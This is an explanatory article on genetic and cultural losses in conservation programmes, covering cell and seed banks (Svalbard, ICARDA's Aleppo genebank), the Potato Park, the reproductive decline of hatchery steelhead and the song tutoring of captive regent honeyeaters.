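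Coyne's larger worry, shared by many conservation biologists, is that storing cells will make it easier to destroy habitat. The politics of the agreement give some grounds for this. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum welcomed the agreement, writing that de-extinction technology could help create a future "where populations are never at risk". The administration he serves in has just removed habitat from the regulatory definition of "harm" to a protected species, according to *How Trump and Congress Are Attacking the Endangered Species Act*, a campaign page by Earthjustice, which is fighting the change in court.

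Colossal answers that banking supplements habitat protection and has to happen early. In Cyprus Mail's *US to create genomic and cellular biovault for endangered species* (2026), Lamm says the aim is to store samples before populations fall too far to recover. The ferret supports the case for banking early, because Willa's genes would have been lost if Wyoming's biologists had waited until cloning worked. A sample costs little compared with a captive herd, and it can't be taken once the animals are gone.

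The case for taking samples is therefore strong, and it doesn't depend on trusting Burgum. There is also no good evidence that cell banks have caused governments to protect less land. This administration was already weakening habitat rules before the agreement. The Service also had an earlier banking project with the non-profit Revive & Restore, and The Wildlife Society reported the project's first 24 species. Still, officials can cite a cell bank when they approve a mine. The agreement costs no federal funds, but it may take time away from field conservation because Colossal expects federal biologists to collect most of the samples.

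Preserving cells also does little for a species unless people use the extra time to address the threats it faces in the wild. The ferrets' main problem there is a shortage of prairie dogs. Ranchers poisoned prairie dogs for decades, and plague, a disease people brought to North America, still kills both prairie dogs and ferrets. Crews dust burrows with insecticide to kill the fleas that spread it, and they vaccinate ferrets by hand. Willa's genes may make the captive population healthier, but her descendants will still need protection from plague in the wild.

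## Seeds in a vault: Svalbard and the Aleppo collection

Frozen cells have so far added a few animals to existing populations, while frozen seeds have helped replace an entire collection. The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) kept a genebank, a store of crop varieties and their wild relatives, near Aleppo in Syria. After war cut staff off from the building, they withdrew duplicate seeds from a vault in the Norwegian Arctic and began regrowing the collection in Lebanon and Morocco.

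### Drying, freezing and regrowing

Collectors gather ripe seeds from many plants. The bank's staff clean them and leave them for weeks in a cool room with very dry air, then seal them in foil packets or glass jars and freeze them at about −18 °C. Drying slows the reactions that age a seed and removes water that would freeze and tear its cells. An old rule of thumb for temperatures above freezing is that a seed's storage life doubles with each percentage point of moisture it loses, and again with every 5 or 6 °C of cooling.

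Stored seeds eventually die. Every ten years or so, staff take a few from each sample, put them on damp paper and count how many sprout. The lifespans of seeds in one batch roughly follow a bell curve, so germination declines slowly for a long time and then quickly. Once it has dropped to about 85 per cent of its starting level, banks usually sow some of the seed, keep the plants from crossing with other varieties, and harvest a fresh batch to dry.

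Each regrowing counts as one generation in the drift formula. A seed bank sample regrown from 50 plants every 50 years goes through four generations in two centuries and keeps about 96 per cent of its heterozygosity. An isolated field population of the same effective size that reproduces every year would keep about 13 per cent over the same period.

Some species' seeds can't be stored by drying and freezing. Botanists call seeds that survive drying orthodox and those that don't recalcitrant. World Sensorium's *KEW's Millennium Seed Bank* lists oaks and chestnuts among the trees with recalcitrant seeds. These seeds stay active as they ripen instead of shutting down, and they lack enough of the sugars and proteins that protect an orthodox seed's membranes as it dries. Freezing them wet doesn't work either, because the ice damages them. Laboratories can sometimes cut out the embryo and cool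 it very fast in liquid nitrogen, but they have to work out a method for each species.

### Two large vaults

Norway opened the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in 2008, at the end of a 120-metre tunnel into a frozen mountain. It held 1,401,285 samples in June 2026, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026). In October, 21 genebanks added more than 16,000 samples. These included 773 from Ukraine, the country's first deposit since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026).

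The Svalbard Global Seed Vault's website lists 6,536 species, with an average of more than 200 samples each. The vault holds many samples of the same few crops because breeders need the variation within a crop. The Millennium Seed Bank, which the Royal Botanic Gardens, Kew, runs in southern England, specialises in wild plants. It stores about 2.5 billion seeds from around 40,000 species (Hasnath, 2025, *Seed bank in England marks 25 years of preserving plant diversity*). A handful of these species no longer grow in the wild, according to BBC Science Focus (*The world's biggest 'doomsday vault' has now been opened. Here's what's inside*).

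Svalbard's vault stores backup seeds for other genebanks. Each genebank still owns the seeds it deposits, and nobody else can withdraw them. The vault's staff don't test the seeds. The depositor tests the copy it kept and is supposed to send fresh seed when the old seed weakens. If it fails to do so, its seeds in Svalbard can die without being replaced.

From 1984, the Nordic countries' genebank stored backup seeds in a disused coal mine in Svalbard. The frozen ground kept them at −3 to −4 °C without cooling equipment, according to *The Svalbard Global Seed Vault*, a history of the project. Today's vault uses machines to reach −18 °C, but if they failed, the mountain would still keep the seeds below freezing for a long time.

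### From Aleppo to the Arctic and back

ICARDA's genebank at Tel Hadia, about 33 km south of Aleppo, held 141,052 samples, including wheat, barley, lentils, chickpeas and faba beans. Many were landraces, varieties that farmers had developed in one place over generations. Some of those landraces probably no longer grow in any field.

The centre began sending duplicates to Svalbard in 2008, three years before the war. By March 2011 it had more than 100,000 samples there. Most of its staff left Syria in 2012, but a few Syrian employees stayed and packed another 14,363 samples. They timed three shipments around the fighting, and the vault opened specially to receive them. The last shipment left Aleppo in January 2014, by which time 83 per cent of the collection had a copy in Svalbard. Staff also sent Turkey's national genebank 13,939 samples that had no copy anywhere else. Armed groups later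 occupied Tel Hadia, and long power cuts probably damaged whatever seed was left.

In September 2015 ICARDA made the first withdrawal in the vault's history, and it collected more boxes in 2017 and 2019. It lost only 1,657 samples, just over 1 per cent of the original collection, according to *An International Rescue Mission from Syria to Svalbard* (2020) by the Crop Trust, which helps to fund the vault. The figures imply that about 9,000 samples had copies only in other genebanks, but Svalbard had the freshest seed and by far the largest share in one place.

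The packets held too few seeds to distribute, so ICARDA had to multiply them first. It has regrown more than 30,000 samples a year since 2016. Its staff grow cultivated wheat, barley, lentils and chickpeas in Morocco, and faba beans, forage plants and wild relatives in Lebanon. Cereals are fairly easy to grow in large numbers, but faba beans and many wild species are harder because insects carry pollen from one variety to another. The Lebanese station therefore grows them in 240 isolation cages and puts bumblebees inside 200 of them.

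Part of each harvest goes to breeders and researchers, part into ICARDA's own cold rooms, and part back to Svalbard. ICARDA had returned 81,007 new duplicates by September 2020 and sent another 1,172 samples in June 2026. The Crop Trust expected the rebuilding to continue until at least 2030.

The vault's coordinator, Åsmund Asdal, told the Crop Trust that all the withdrawn samples germinated well. None had spent more than about eleven years there, so the result is good evidence for keeping duplicates but doesn't do much to show that seeds will last for centuries. Nobody has yet run a seed bank at −18 °C for a century. Estimates of longer survival come largely from experiments that age seeds quickly in warm, damp air.

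### People, land and records

Zakaria Kehel, a scientist at ICARDA, told Nature Middle East (2020) that it was easy to move experienced staff from Aleppo to Lebanon, and that governments had provided buildings and money. Many of the plants could also grow in their natural habitat in the region, and the collection's users were nearby. Morocco and Lebanon had land with suitable climates, and ICARDA already had a station in Lebanon.

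It also had records. The number on each packet leads to a database entry, which typically gives the plant's name and where and when somebody collected it. Without these entries, a breeder looking for barley from a dry hillside would have to grow thousands of unlabelled samples. The stored seeds of the Ardennes grass *Bromus bromoideus* were of no use for decades because nobody knew about them.

ICARDA's survival as an organisation mattered just as much. Had it closed in 2014, its seeds in Svalbard would still have been alive, but the only body entitled to withdraw them would have gone. An archive, whether of seeds or recorded speech, is useful only if somebody is able and willing to reopen it. That willingness can require sacrifice. During the siege of Leningrad in the Second World War, some staff of the city's plant institute starved to death while guarding a collection full of edible seeds.

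Many genebanks have less support than ICARDA did. The world has about 1,750 genebanks, with nearly 7.4 million samples, according to *Genebanks at Risk* (2023). A flood in 2011 destroyed part of Thailand's collection of 20,000 unique rice samples. Other genebanks can't afford to test and regrow their seeds on time, so they probably lose varieties even without a disaster.

### Mustard from before a drought

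Even a perfectly run seed bank returns plants suited to the conditions of the year someone collected them. Franks, Sim and Weis (2007), in *Rapid evolution of flowering time by an annual plant*, measured how much difference a few years can make. They collected seeds of field mustard, *Brassica rapa*, from two sites in southern California in 1997 and again in 2004, after a drought from 2000 to 2004 had shortened the growing season. One site had sandy soil that dried out fast, while the other stayed moist longer.

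They first grew both sets of seeds for a generation in a greenhouse, so that the age and condition of the stored seed wouldn't affect the result. There they bred ancestors with ancestors, descendants with descendants, and ancestors with descendants. They then grew all three kinds of offspring side by side, with watering that imitated short, medium and long seasons.

In the long season, descendants from the dry site flowered 1.9 days earlier than their ancestors, and those from the wet site flowered 8.5 days earlier. Because all the plants grew in the same conditions, the difference had to be genetic. The crosses flowered about midway between ancestors and descendants, as expected if many genes each had a small effect. Early flowering lets a plant set seed before the soil dries out. In a simulated short season, 50 per cent of the wet-site ancestors survived, compared with 60 per cent of the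 crosses and 75 per cent of the descendants. Among plants from the dry site, which already flowered early, survival didn't differ between the generations.

Franks and colleagues checked whether natural selection was strong enough to cause this change, using a standard equation from breeding:

R = n × S × h²

Here R is the expected change, n is the number of generations, S is the change in average flowering time that selection makes among the parents of each generation, and h² is the share of the variation that the young inherit. For the wet site, seven generations with S at −7.67 days and h² at 0.46 give a predicted shift of almost 25 days. The real shift was about a third of that, so selection was more than strong enough to produce it. The smaller shift isn't surprising, because the researchers measured S in a single drought year and the drought covered only five of the seven years.

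The stored seeds had stayed the same while the population they came from evolved. A manager who used the 1997 seeds to restore the wet site in a short season could expect to lose half the plants, twice the share lost with seeds from 2004. The mustard is an annual weed with plenty of genetic variation, and Franks and colleagues accept that other species may adapt more slowly. Trees have fewer generations in which to adapt. But diseases, pests and pollinators also change while a seed is in storage, and a wheat variety frozen in 1980 has never been exposed to the strains of rust fungus that have evolved since.

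Stored seeds can also be useful because they don't evolve. If wet years return, late-flowering plants may do better, since they have longer to grow before making seeds. The experiment doesn't show this, because nearly every plant survived the long season. Still, a living population may have lost genes that it will need again, and a seed bank may be the only place left to get them.

### The Potato Park

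Farmers who replant a crop every year let it keep evolving. In the Potato Park, near Cusco in the Peruvian Andes, five Quechua communities (older accounts say six) jointly manage about 9,000 hectares. *Reflections and lessons from the SKI delegation visit to the Potato Park*, by Sanga, Kesselman and Wynberg, describes a visit after a conference in November 2025. More than 7,000 people live in the park and grow over 1,300 varieties of native potato. Families have plots at different altitudes, and as temperatures rise they are trying crops higher up the mountain. The park's own seed bank lends varieties to farmers, who return them after the harvest.

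*Andean Potato Varieties Once Lost, Now Safeguarded Forever* (Crop Trust, 2015) reports that representatives of the park took 750 potato seeds to Svalbard in August 2015. The title overstates what the seeds can preserve. Farmers grow potatoes from tubers, so every plant of a variety is a clone. A true seed comes from a flower and combines genes in a new way, so it grows into a new kind of potato. The seeds in Svalbard preserve many of the genes but can't grow into exact copies of the parent varieties. The International Potato Center in Lima preserves varieties by keeping them as small living plants in test tubes.

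Before the deposit, the park's farmers had to learn to pollinate potato flowers by hand and collect the seeds. They sent some to the Arctic and used others to breed new varieties for their own communities.

The communities also preserve knowledge and practices that a seed vault could keep only as notes. People know, for example, which potatoes suit a cold slope, how to freeze-dry them for winter, and how to predict a good harvest from wild plants. Sanga and colleagues describe a ceremony each May to keep the potato's spirit in the community, and mothers who teach their daughters to gather and use medicinal plants.

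The park's communities also govern themselves. They hold their land collectively, share income under customary law and put 10 per cent of their businesses' revenue into a common fund. Their 2004 agreement with the International Potato Center forbids patents on the genetic knowledge they share, according to Earth Island Journal's *In the Peruvian Andes, Indigenous potato farmers are working with researchers*. Svalbard's depositors keep ownership of their seeds, but the park's residents also decide how people grow, exchange and use the potatoes.

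Even so, the park has needed a genebank. Of its roughly 1,345 varieties, farmers collected 779 locally, 157 came through exchange, and 410 came back from the Potato Center, according to FAO's *Conservation and Sustainable Use of Native Potato Diversity in the "Potato Park"*. Farmers had lost many of those now growing at higher altitudes and could replant them only because the genebank had copies.

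Communities don't always keep growing the varieties returned to them. *Dynamic guardianship of potato landraces by Andean communities* (2021) followed up on the 1,519 varieties that the Potato Center had returned to 135 Peruvian communities since 1997. From a survey of 301 households, it estimated that 56 per cent of recipients had given up the returned potatoes by the fourth year. About 36 per cent still grew them in year five and 18 per cent in year fifteen. Households kept them longer if a woman managed the plot or more people were available to work on it.

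These figures probably overstate the loss, since a neighbour may still grow what one household has dropped. The most common reason farmers gave up the potatoes was crop damage from the weather, especially frost and hail. Others lacked labour or planting material, and few gave them up because they didn't value them. The Potato Center can send replacements, but a community has to write and ask for them. The whole programme of returns costs less than $5,000 a year.

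## Breeding that changes the animal: hatchery steelhead trout

A captive population keeps evolving, towards traits that help its animals breed in captivity. Some of the best evidence comes from steelhead, rainbow trout that hatch in rivers, grow up at sea and return to spawn. Hatcheries release billions of young salmon and steelhead into North Pacific rivers each year, and in a few of those rivers biologists have used DNA to work out which returning adults left offspring.

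A hatchery typically keeps a steelhead for only its first year. Staff take eggs and sperm from returning adults, raise the young in tanks and release them to swim to the ocean. Even this short stay can change the traits the next generation inherits.

### How captivity selects

*Evolution of Peromyscus leucopus Mice in Response to a Captive Environment* summarises three ways, recognised by Darwin, in which captive animals evolve. Keepers may breed the animals they like, such as the tame ones. Captivity may favour certain animals, such as those that eat pellets readily or stay calm in a crowd. Selection also stops favouring traits that help only in the wild. A young trout that ignores herons won't live long in a river, but in a covered tank it survives and may pass on its boldness. Hatchery staff also decide which adults to pair, so a male no longer has to win a mate.

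Adaptation to captivity is separate from drift, inbreeding and the loss of learned behaviour, and it can happen even when a population keeps nearly all its genetic diversity. A breeding programme for the houbara bustard, a desert bird, had kept 98 per cent of its initial diversity by 2007, according to *Does recognized genetic management in supportive breeding prevent genetic changes*. Yet captivity had favoured males that displayed more and produced more sperm, and females that laid more eggs. These changes may not be harmful, since wild females probably prefer such males too, but nobody had tested this.

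### The dam on the Hood River

On Oregon's Hood River, a dam blocked every steelhead on its way to the spawning grounds. Staff took a piece of fin from each fish before passing it upstream, so geneticists could later match adults to their parents and calculate relative reproductive success. This is the average number of offspring per hatchery fish divided by the average per wild fish. A value of 0.9 means that hatchery fish averaged nine offspring for every ten produced by wild fish.

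Hatchery fish with two wild parents scored between 0.74 and 0.85, depending on how the researchers allowed for fish that anglers had caught. Christie, Ford and Blouin (2014), in *On the reproductive success of early-generation hatchery fish in the wild*, point out that comparing hatchery fish with wild fish can't separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing, because only the hatchery fish grew up in tanks.

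Araki, Cooper and Blouin avoided this problem in 2007 by comparing hatchery fish that had two wild parents with hatchery fish that had one wild parent and one from the hatchery. Both groups grew up together in the same conditions. When they returned to the river to spawn, the fish with a hatchery parent left 55 to 60 per cent as many offspring as the others. This result is the source of the often-quoted loss of about 40 per cent in reproductive success per captive-reared generation.

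The loss also carried over to fish that had never been in a hatchery. River-born steelhead with two hatchery parents had 37 per cent of the reproductive success of those with two wild parents.

These results show a heritable change, but not that the fish had adapted to the hatchery. Evidence of adaptation came in 2012, when Christie, Marine, French and Blouin compared first-generation hatchery fish with wild fish as parents in the hatchery. The hatchery fish produced almost twice as many returning offspring. Among the wild parents, those that did best in the hatchery had offspring that did worst in the river. Fish with generally poor genes should do badly in both places, so this trade-off points to adaptation.

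Hatcheries probably select partly for fast growth. Wild steelhead usually spend about two years in the river before migrating, but hatcheries feed them heavily and release them at one year old, and bigger fish survive better at sea. *Offspring of first-generation hatchery steelhead trout (Oncorhynchus mykiss) grow faster* reports that the young of hatchery fish outgrew those of wild fish in the hatchery but survived worse in the wild. Biologists still don't know exactly which traits hatcheries select for.

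### Three generations and fifty

If every captive generation kept 60 per cent of the previous one's success in the wild, three generations would leave 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or about 22 per cent, of the original success. This is only an illustration, because the Hood River experiment didn't measure a third generation and its results for the first two don't fit a constant rate. The first generation lost 15 to 26 per cent, and the young of a hatchery parent lost another 40 to 45 per cent. That leaves 41 to 51 per cent after two generations, whereas a steady 40 per cent loss would leave 36.

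The loss also need not be the same every time, because selection should slow once the gene versions that suit a tank have become common.

Fruit flies allow a much longer test. *Rapid genetic deterioration in captive populations* (Woodworth, Montgomery and colleagues, 2002) describes 23 populations, with effective sizes from 25 to 500, kept in easy laboratory conditions for 50 generations. By the end, inbreeding had made the small populations breed less well even in captivity, while some of the large ones bred better there than before. The researchers then moved all of them to conditions meant to represent the wild, where their reproductive fitness was 64 to 86 per cent lower than that of the control flies. The largest and smallest populations did worst, which is consistent with adaptation to captivity in the large ones and inbreeding in the small ones.

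The flies' decline averages about 2 to 4 per cent per generation over 50 generations, at most a tenth of the steelhead rate. After its 37 generations in captivity, the Socorro dove would keep between 23 and 47 per cent of its original fitness in the wild at the flies' rate and less than a hundred-millionth at the steelhead rate, though neither number is a sensible forecast for a dove.

### Other rivers, and results that found little harm

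Christie, Ford and Blouin combined 51 estimates from six rivers and found that hatchery fish averaged half the reproductive success of wild ones. All the programmes had started with local fish, though some later bred mostly from their own returning hatchery fish.

| River and fish | Share of hatchery parents that were wild | Success relative to wild fish |
|---|---|---|
| Hood River, steelhead | All | 0.74 |
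| Umpqua River, coho salmon | 50% | 0.64 |
| Johnson Creek, Chinook salmon | 98% | 0.63 |
| Malbaie River, Atlantic salmon | Nearly all | 0.49 |
| Wenatchee River, Chinook salmon | 30% | 0.45 |
| Little Sheep Creek, steelhead | 10% | 0.38 |

The overall reduction in breeding success is well established, but its cause isn't. On the Umpqua and the Wenatchee, fish with more hatchery ancestry did no worse than fish with less, so those studies give no evidence of genetic change. Upbringing explains part of the gap on the Wenatchee, because hatchery salmon tended to spawn further downstream, where all fish left fewer young. Hatchery males in some rivers also returned younger and smaller, which put them at a disadvantage.

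Finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists, because most salmon leave no surviving offspring and a few leave many. In simulations by Christie and colleagues, samples of 400 fish usually missed a 10 per cent loss, and half of the real estimates came from samples of fewer than 250.

The result for the Johnson Creek programme depends on which adults are counted. *Supportive breeding boosts natural population abundance with minimal negative impacts on fitness* drew on 13 years of data and 7,481 fish, and mostly found no significant difference between hatchery and wild fish. But its main comparison left out adults with no returning offspring. The 2014 review used the figures for all adults, which gave the 0.63 in the table. This lower figure is better because leaving out adults with no returning offspring hides any tendency of hatchery fish to fail more often.

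The evidence from steelhead on the Wenatchee is more encouraging. Hatchery fish with two hatchery parents had less than a fifth of the spawning success of natural fish, but hatchery females with two natural parents did as well as natural fish or better, according to *Broodstock History Strongly Influences Natural Spawning Success in Hatchery Steelhead (Oncorhynchus mykiss)* (2016). One generation in a hatchery therefore does not always do measurable harm. The effects of one captive generation can also differ between populations of the same species, as they did among the nine brook trout populations in *Population correlates of rapid captive‐induced maladaptation in a wild fish*. The least genetically diverse of these had the most deaths in captivity.

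Recent genetic work supports a rapid inherited effect. Christie, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Heritable Genetic Effects Caused by a Single Generation of Captive Breeding*, crossed wild-born and first-generation hatchery steelhead from Oregon's Siletz River in every combination, raised the young in identical conditions and measured gene activity in 120 of them. Between young with two hatchery parents and young with two wild-born parents, 385 genes differed in activity. Among young with one parent of each kind, only five genes differed between those with a hatchery mother and those with a hatchery father. Gene activity in these mixed young was about midway between the other two groups. If the mothers' condition had caused the pattern, they should have resembled other young with the same kind of mother.

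The statistical evidence is weaker than the contrast between 385 and five suggests. When the researchers shuffled the fish at random between groups, nearly 5 per cent of the shuffles produced at least 385 differences. But the team had earlier found hundreds of similar differences in Hood River fish, which makes a fluke unlikely. Some of the changes may be epigenetic, meaning that chemical marks on the DNA altered gene activity without changing the genes themselves. Such marks might fade faster after release than genetic changes would.

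### Slowing it down

Frankham's equation for adaptation to captivity extends the one for the mustard plants by allowing for the loss of genetic variation. In a simple form it is

change = S × h² × (1 + r + r² + … + r^(t−1)), where r = 1 − 1/(2Ne)

S is the strength of selection, h² the inherited share of the variation, t the number of generations and Ne the effective population size. A large population keeps more variation, so selection has a larger effect. After 50 generations the sum in brackets is about 49 for an effective size of 500 and 32 for a size of 25. After three generations it is close to 3 for both, so in a short programme the number of generations matters far more than population size.

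Managers can reduce the number of generations in captivity by breeding animals later in life, though some will die before they breed. They can also use frozen sperm from the founders. Half of the offspring's genes then come directly from a wild animal, even if the mother's family has been in captivity for ten generations.

Keeping the same number of offspring from every pair prevents the pairs that breed best in captivity from dominating the next generation. It also raises the effective population size, which reduces genetic drift. But selection can still act among siblings, and protecting weak families can preserve harmful genes.

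Wilder conditions reduce S, but managers need to know which conditions to change. *A single generation of domestication heritably alters the expression of hundreds of genes* suggests that crowding may drive much of the early change in steelhead. If so, keeping the fish at lower densities is an obvious thing to try.

Woodworth and colleagues suggest splitting a captive population into several small ones. Ten groups of 50 would each adapt to captivity about a fifth less over 50 generations than one group of 500, according to the equation. Each would also lose about 40 per cent of its heterozygosity, compared with 5 per cent in the large group. Managers could recover much of that heterozygosity by crossing the groups before release, because each group will have lost different gene versions by chance. The animals would be inbred until then, so splitting makes most sense when managers can move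 a few animals between groups.

These methods don't always work. Keepers of the delta smelt, a small Californian fish, chose pairs to limit inbreeding, evened out family sizes and regularly added wild fish. *Loss of plasticity in maturation timing after ten years of captive spawning* reports that the fish with the most hatchery ancestry still bred best in the hatchery.

Another approach is to let steelhead breed in the river and then collect their eggs. Van Doornik, Berejikian and Claiborne (2025), in *Genetic monitoring of a long-term, large-scale experimental steelhead supplementation program*, studied six rivers around Hood Canal, an inlet in Washington State far from the Hood River. In three of them, staff washed some of the eggs out of natural nests, so the parents had already chosen their mates and nest sites. They raised the young and released most of them at two years old, or as adults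 at four or five. The other three rivers received no fish.

Over 17 years, neither genetic diversity nor effective population size changed significantly in any of the rivers. Released adults bred successfully and produced more than half of the sampled young in one river in some years. But the researchers couldn't measure whether those adults left fewer offspring than wild ones, so the results are encouraging about genetic drift but provide little evidence about adaptation to captivity. Fish numbers rose during the programme, then fell to slightly above their starting level. An earlier steelhead programme did better. Berejikian and Van Doornik (2018), in *Increased natural reproduction and genetic diversity one generation after cessation*, counted 2.6 times as many nests in the generation after it.

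### Whether it is still the same animal

A hatchery steelhead is a steelhead by descent, and it can breed with wild ones. Farmed rainbow trout belong to the same species, even though people have fully domesticated them. A species can therefore survive under its old name while its members become a different kind of animal.

Wild populations also evolve, so change alone can't be what is lost in captivity. The mustard evolved within seven years, and the later plants were still real mustard. *Offspring survival changes over generations of captive breeding* describes conservation programmes as aiming "to halt evolution", which never stops in nature. The aim still makes sense for a population that is supposed to return to the wild. Hatchery steelhead adapt to being fed by people rather than to the river their wild relatives live in, and the better they adapt, the more they depend on people to survive.

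Natural selection resumes after release, as Rolston said in answer to such worries, but it works by killing the fish unsuited to the river or leaving them without offspring, and a small population may not survive that. If captivity has completely replaced a useful gene version, selection can't bring it back without a new mutation or a wild mate. Any remaining wild fish may be harmed too. *Captive-bred Atlantic salmon released into the wild have fewer offspring* found that captive-bred spawners lowered the productivity of the whole population.

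The Hood River researchers could measure the harm done by captivity because wild steelhead were still arriving at the same dam for comparison. A species that is Extinct in the Wild has no wild population to compare with. Its keepers can track diversity, growth and breeding success in captivity, but breeding well there may be a sign of adaptation to captivity. Finding out how well the animals can still live in the wild requires releasing some and counting their young.

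## Songs lost in captivity: the regent honeyeater

A songbird learns its song from other birds, so it can lose that song in a single generation without the genetic changes that make hatchery steelhead do worse in the river. The regent honeyeater, a black and yellow nectar-eater from south-eastern Australia, once travelled in flocks of hundreds. Fewer than 300 remain in the wild, according to BirdLife Australia's *A record-breaking Regent Honeyeater release season* (2025), and some of the wild males have never learned their species' song. Zoos have bred the bird since 1995, and researchers found that zoo-bred males sang a song that no wild honeyeater sings.

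### How a young male learns

Songbirds and parrots make up over 40 per cent of bird species, and they learn many of their sounds from one another (Crates, Appleby and colleagues, 2025, *Conserving avian vocal culture*). A young songbird listens to adults and remembers what it hears, then babbles and gradually corrects its own sounds until they match. Parrots can add new sounds all their lives, but in many songbirds the song hardly changes after about one year of age. The regent honeyeater seems to be one of these songbirds.

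A male honeyeater can't learn his song from his father, who stays silent while raising chicks and chases them away before he sings again. The young male has to find other adult males in his first months. That was easy in a flock of hundreds, but breeding groups are now often more than 100 km apart. A young male who finds no adults of his own species may copy whatever other bird is singing nearby.

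In the zoos, the birds lost their song because of how keepers housed them. The captive population began with nestlings, which had not yet learned to sing. Keepers then moved each year's young into a shared aviary at about a month old, because captive fathers also become aggressive toward their young before nesting again. With only each other to copy, the young males grew into adults whose song resembles juvenile babbling.

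### Recording the wild males

Crates, Langmore and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of vocal culture and fitness costs in a critically endangered songbird*, used public sightings and a survey of 1,367 sites to identify 228 wild males between July 2015 and December 2019. They could classify the songs of 146, 47 from clean recordings and the others mostly by ear. A statistical analysis of 15 acoustic features separated the song types, and seven ornithologists who classified sample songs blind agreed with the team 89 per cent of the time.

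Eighteen of the 146 males, or 12 per cent, sang only the songs of other species. Five sounded like little wattlebirds, four like noisy friarbirds and one like an eastern rosella, which is a parrot. These 18 males had fewer other males around them than the rest did, and at least four were more than 100 km from the nearest other known male. Another 20 males, all in the Blue Mountains region near Sydney, sang a "clipped" version of the local song with half the syllables. A few more sang another region's song. These three groups made up 27 per cent of the wild males. The 12 zoo-bred males in the comparison had the simplest songs.

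Males with the wrong song were much less likely to have a mate. In Crates and colleagues' model, their odds were about a tenth of those for males with the local song (coefficient −2.27; e^−2.27 ≈ 0.10). If 90 per cent of males with the local song had mates, about 48 per cent of males with the wrong song would. Mated males with the wrong song were also less likely to reach the egg-laying stage, but among pairs that laid eggs, the male's song made no difference to whether chicks fledged.

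This doesn't prove that the songs put females off, because males with odd songs tend to live where honeyeaters are scarce, and some may be single because there are no females nearby. Six males in the Blue Mountains sang the song of the Northern Tablelands, a breeding area further north, and they too were less likely to have mates. Their song was a complete honeyeater song, so females may prefer the one they know, though six birds is a very small sample. Five of the 18 males who sang other species' songs still found a mate and nested.

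### Two tutors and small classes

Taronga, which runs zoos in Sydney and Dubbo, took in two wild males in 2019 that sang the full Blue Mountains song. Appleby, Langmore and colleagues used them to teach young males over three breeding seasons (*Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird*, 2026). Loudspeakers also played recordings of 25 wild males from sunrise to sunset, about once every 25 seconds at the busiest times of day.

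| Season | Teaching | Young males who learned the song |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | None, recordings only, or one adult with 13 young males | 0 |
| 2021–22 | Recordings only, in small groups | 0 |
| 2021–22 | One adult plus recordings, in small groups | 8 |
| 2022–23 | Live adults, in small groups | 19 |

Recordings alone failed to teach the young birds the song, even after the team doubled the playback rate. The adult male placed with a large group failed too. He arrived late, when the oldest birds had already spent two and a half months without a tutor, and the practising youngsters overwhelmed him and copied each other. In a small group, the adult could dominate the feeders, and the young birds saw the head-bobbing and bill-snapping that go with the song. Keepers now place at most five young birds with each adult, according to Smithsonian magazine's *This Critically Endangered Bird's Song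 Was About to Disappear*.

Four of the second year's pupils became tutors in the third, so the zoos can keep teaching the song without catching more wild birds. By the end, 32 males, or 42 per cent of those in the zoos, sang songs that the analysis couldn't distinguish from the wild one. The yearly results account for only 29 of them, including the two wild tutors. Smithsonian magazine reports that more than half now sing something close to the wild song. The team had to work around the breeding programme and often changed several conditions at once, so the experiment is better evidence that the method works than of why it works.

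While the zoos were teaching the full song, it disappeared from the wild. The only birds now known to sing it are zoo-bred males, both the tutors and those already released. Wild females may prefer the clipped song they grew up with, but Appleby and colleagues chose to keep teaching the full one. They argue that the wild song is eroding too quickly for a breeding programme to keep adjusting to it, and that young wild males could learn a fuller song from released ones. Zoo-bred females may need teaching as well, since an earlier test found that they preferred the zoo males' song. They now grow up hearing the tutors, but nobody has measured whether this changes their preference.

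### Survival and breeding after release

The evidence that wild song helps a released bird is encouraging but limited. Taronga's *Regent Honeyeater study* followed 285 birds released in Victoria and found that those that heard wild honeyeaters' song in their aviaries had a 75 per cent chance of surviving, compared with 63 per cent for the others. The aviaries may have differed in other ways, and survival is not a direct measure of song's main use, which is winning a mate and a territory.

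In 2023 the recovery team released 14 birds among wild pairs nesting in Capertee National Park. Seven were confirmed alive after five weeks, and none tried to breed that season, according to Crates, Roderick and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted nest predator management and zoo-bred supplementation*. Culling nest predators there coincided with a doubling of nest success, from 24 per cent in earlier years to 49 per cent, so song is not the only problem holding the species back. A zoo-bred female from an earlier release did raise three chicks with a wild male that season. The NSW environment department's *Wild success for regent honeyeater breeding program* describes them as the state programme's first confirmed offspring of a zoo-bred and a wild bird.

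Pairing between a zoo-bred male and a wild female took longer, and was first seen in late 2025. The Victorian environment department's *Regent Honeyeater Captive Release & Community Monitoring Project*, which covers an earlier release project, had described it as the last goal still to be met. It followed New South Wales's largest release, of 69 birds, in the Tomalpin Woodlands north of Sydney. BirdLife Australia's *Regent Honeyeater Community Update* (2025) reports at least six successful broods there that season. One father, identified by his leg bands as UWKM, was the first zoo-bred male the team had ever found paired with a wild female, and the pair fledged two chicks.

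UWKM came from a 2022 release and apparently never had a tutor in the zoo. BirdLife Australia's *Another 49 Regent Honeyeaters released on Wonnarua Country* (2024) describes two untutored males from that year singing so convincingly in a mixed flock that observers took them for wild birds. UWKM seems to have been one of the two, and the team thinks he learned from the wild birds around him. If so, some males can probably keep learning after their first year, when the researchers believe song becomes fixed. Another released male used both wild and zoo calls.

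If flocks can teach released birds, releasing them near wild males may help as much as a tutor. This would work only where the wild males still know a regent honeyeater song, and another of the season's fathers at Tomalpin was a wild male that sang like a wattlebird. No one yet knows whether tutored males breed better than untutored ones. The Star's *Teaching the tune of survival* (2026) describes higher breeding rates in the wild only as the scientists' hope.

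### The Hawaiian crow

The last wild pair of ʻalalā, or Hawaiian crows, disappeared in 2002. Crates and colleagues cite a 2017 comparison by Tanimoto, Hart and colleagues, which found that the captive crows had a different range of calls from their wild predecessors. Crows use calls to hold territories and warn each other of danger, which they rarely need to do in an aviary.

Conservationists began releasing captive-bred crows on Hawaiʻi Island in 2016. The Optimist Daily notes that the ʻio, a native hawk, preyed on them. After five years the team took the remaining birds back into captivity, according to Howzit Kohala's *How Scientists Are Pivoting In Their Quest To Save Hawaii's Crows*. Wild-raised crows may once have learned about the hawk from their elders, but the released birds had no elders with experience of it.

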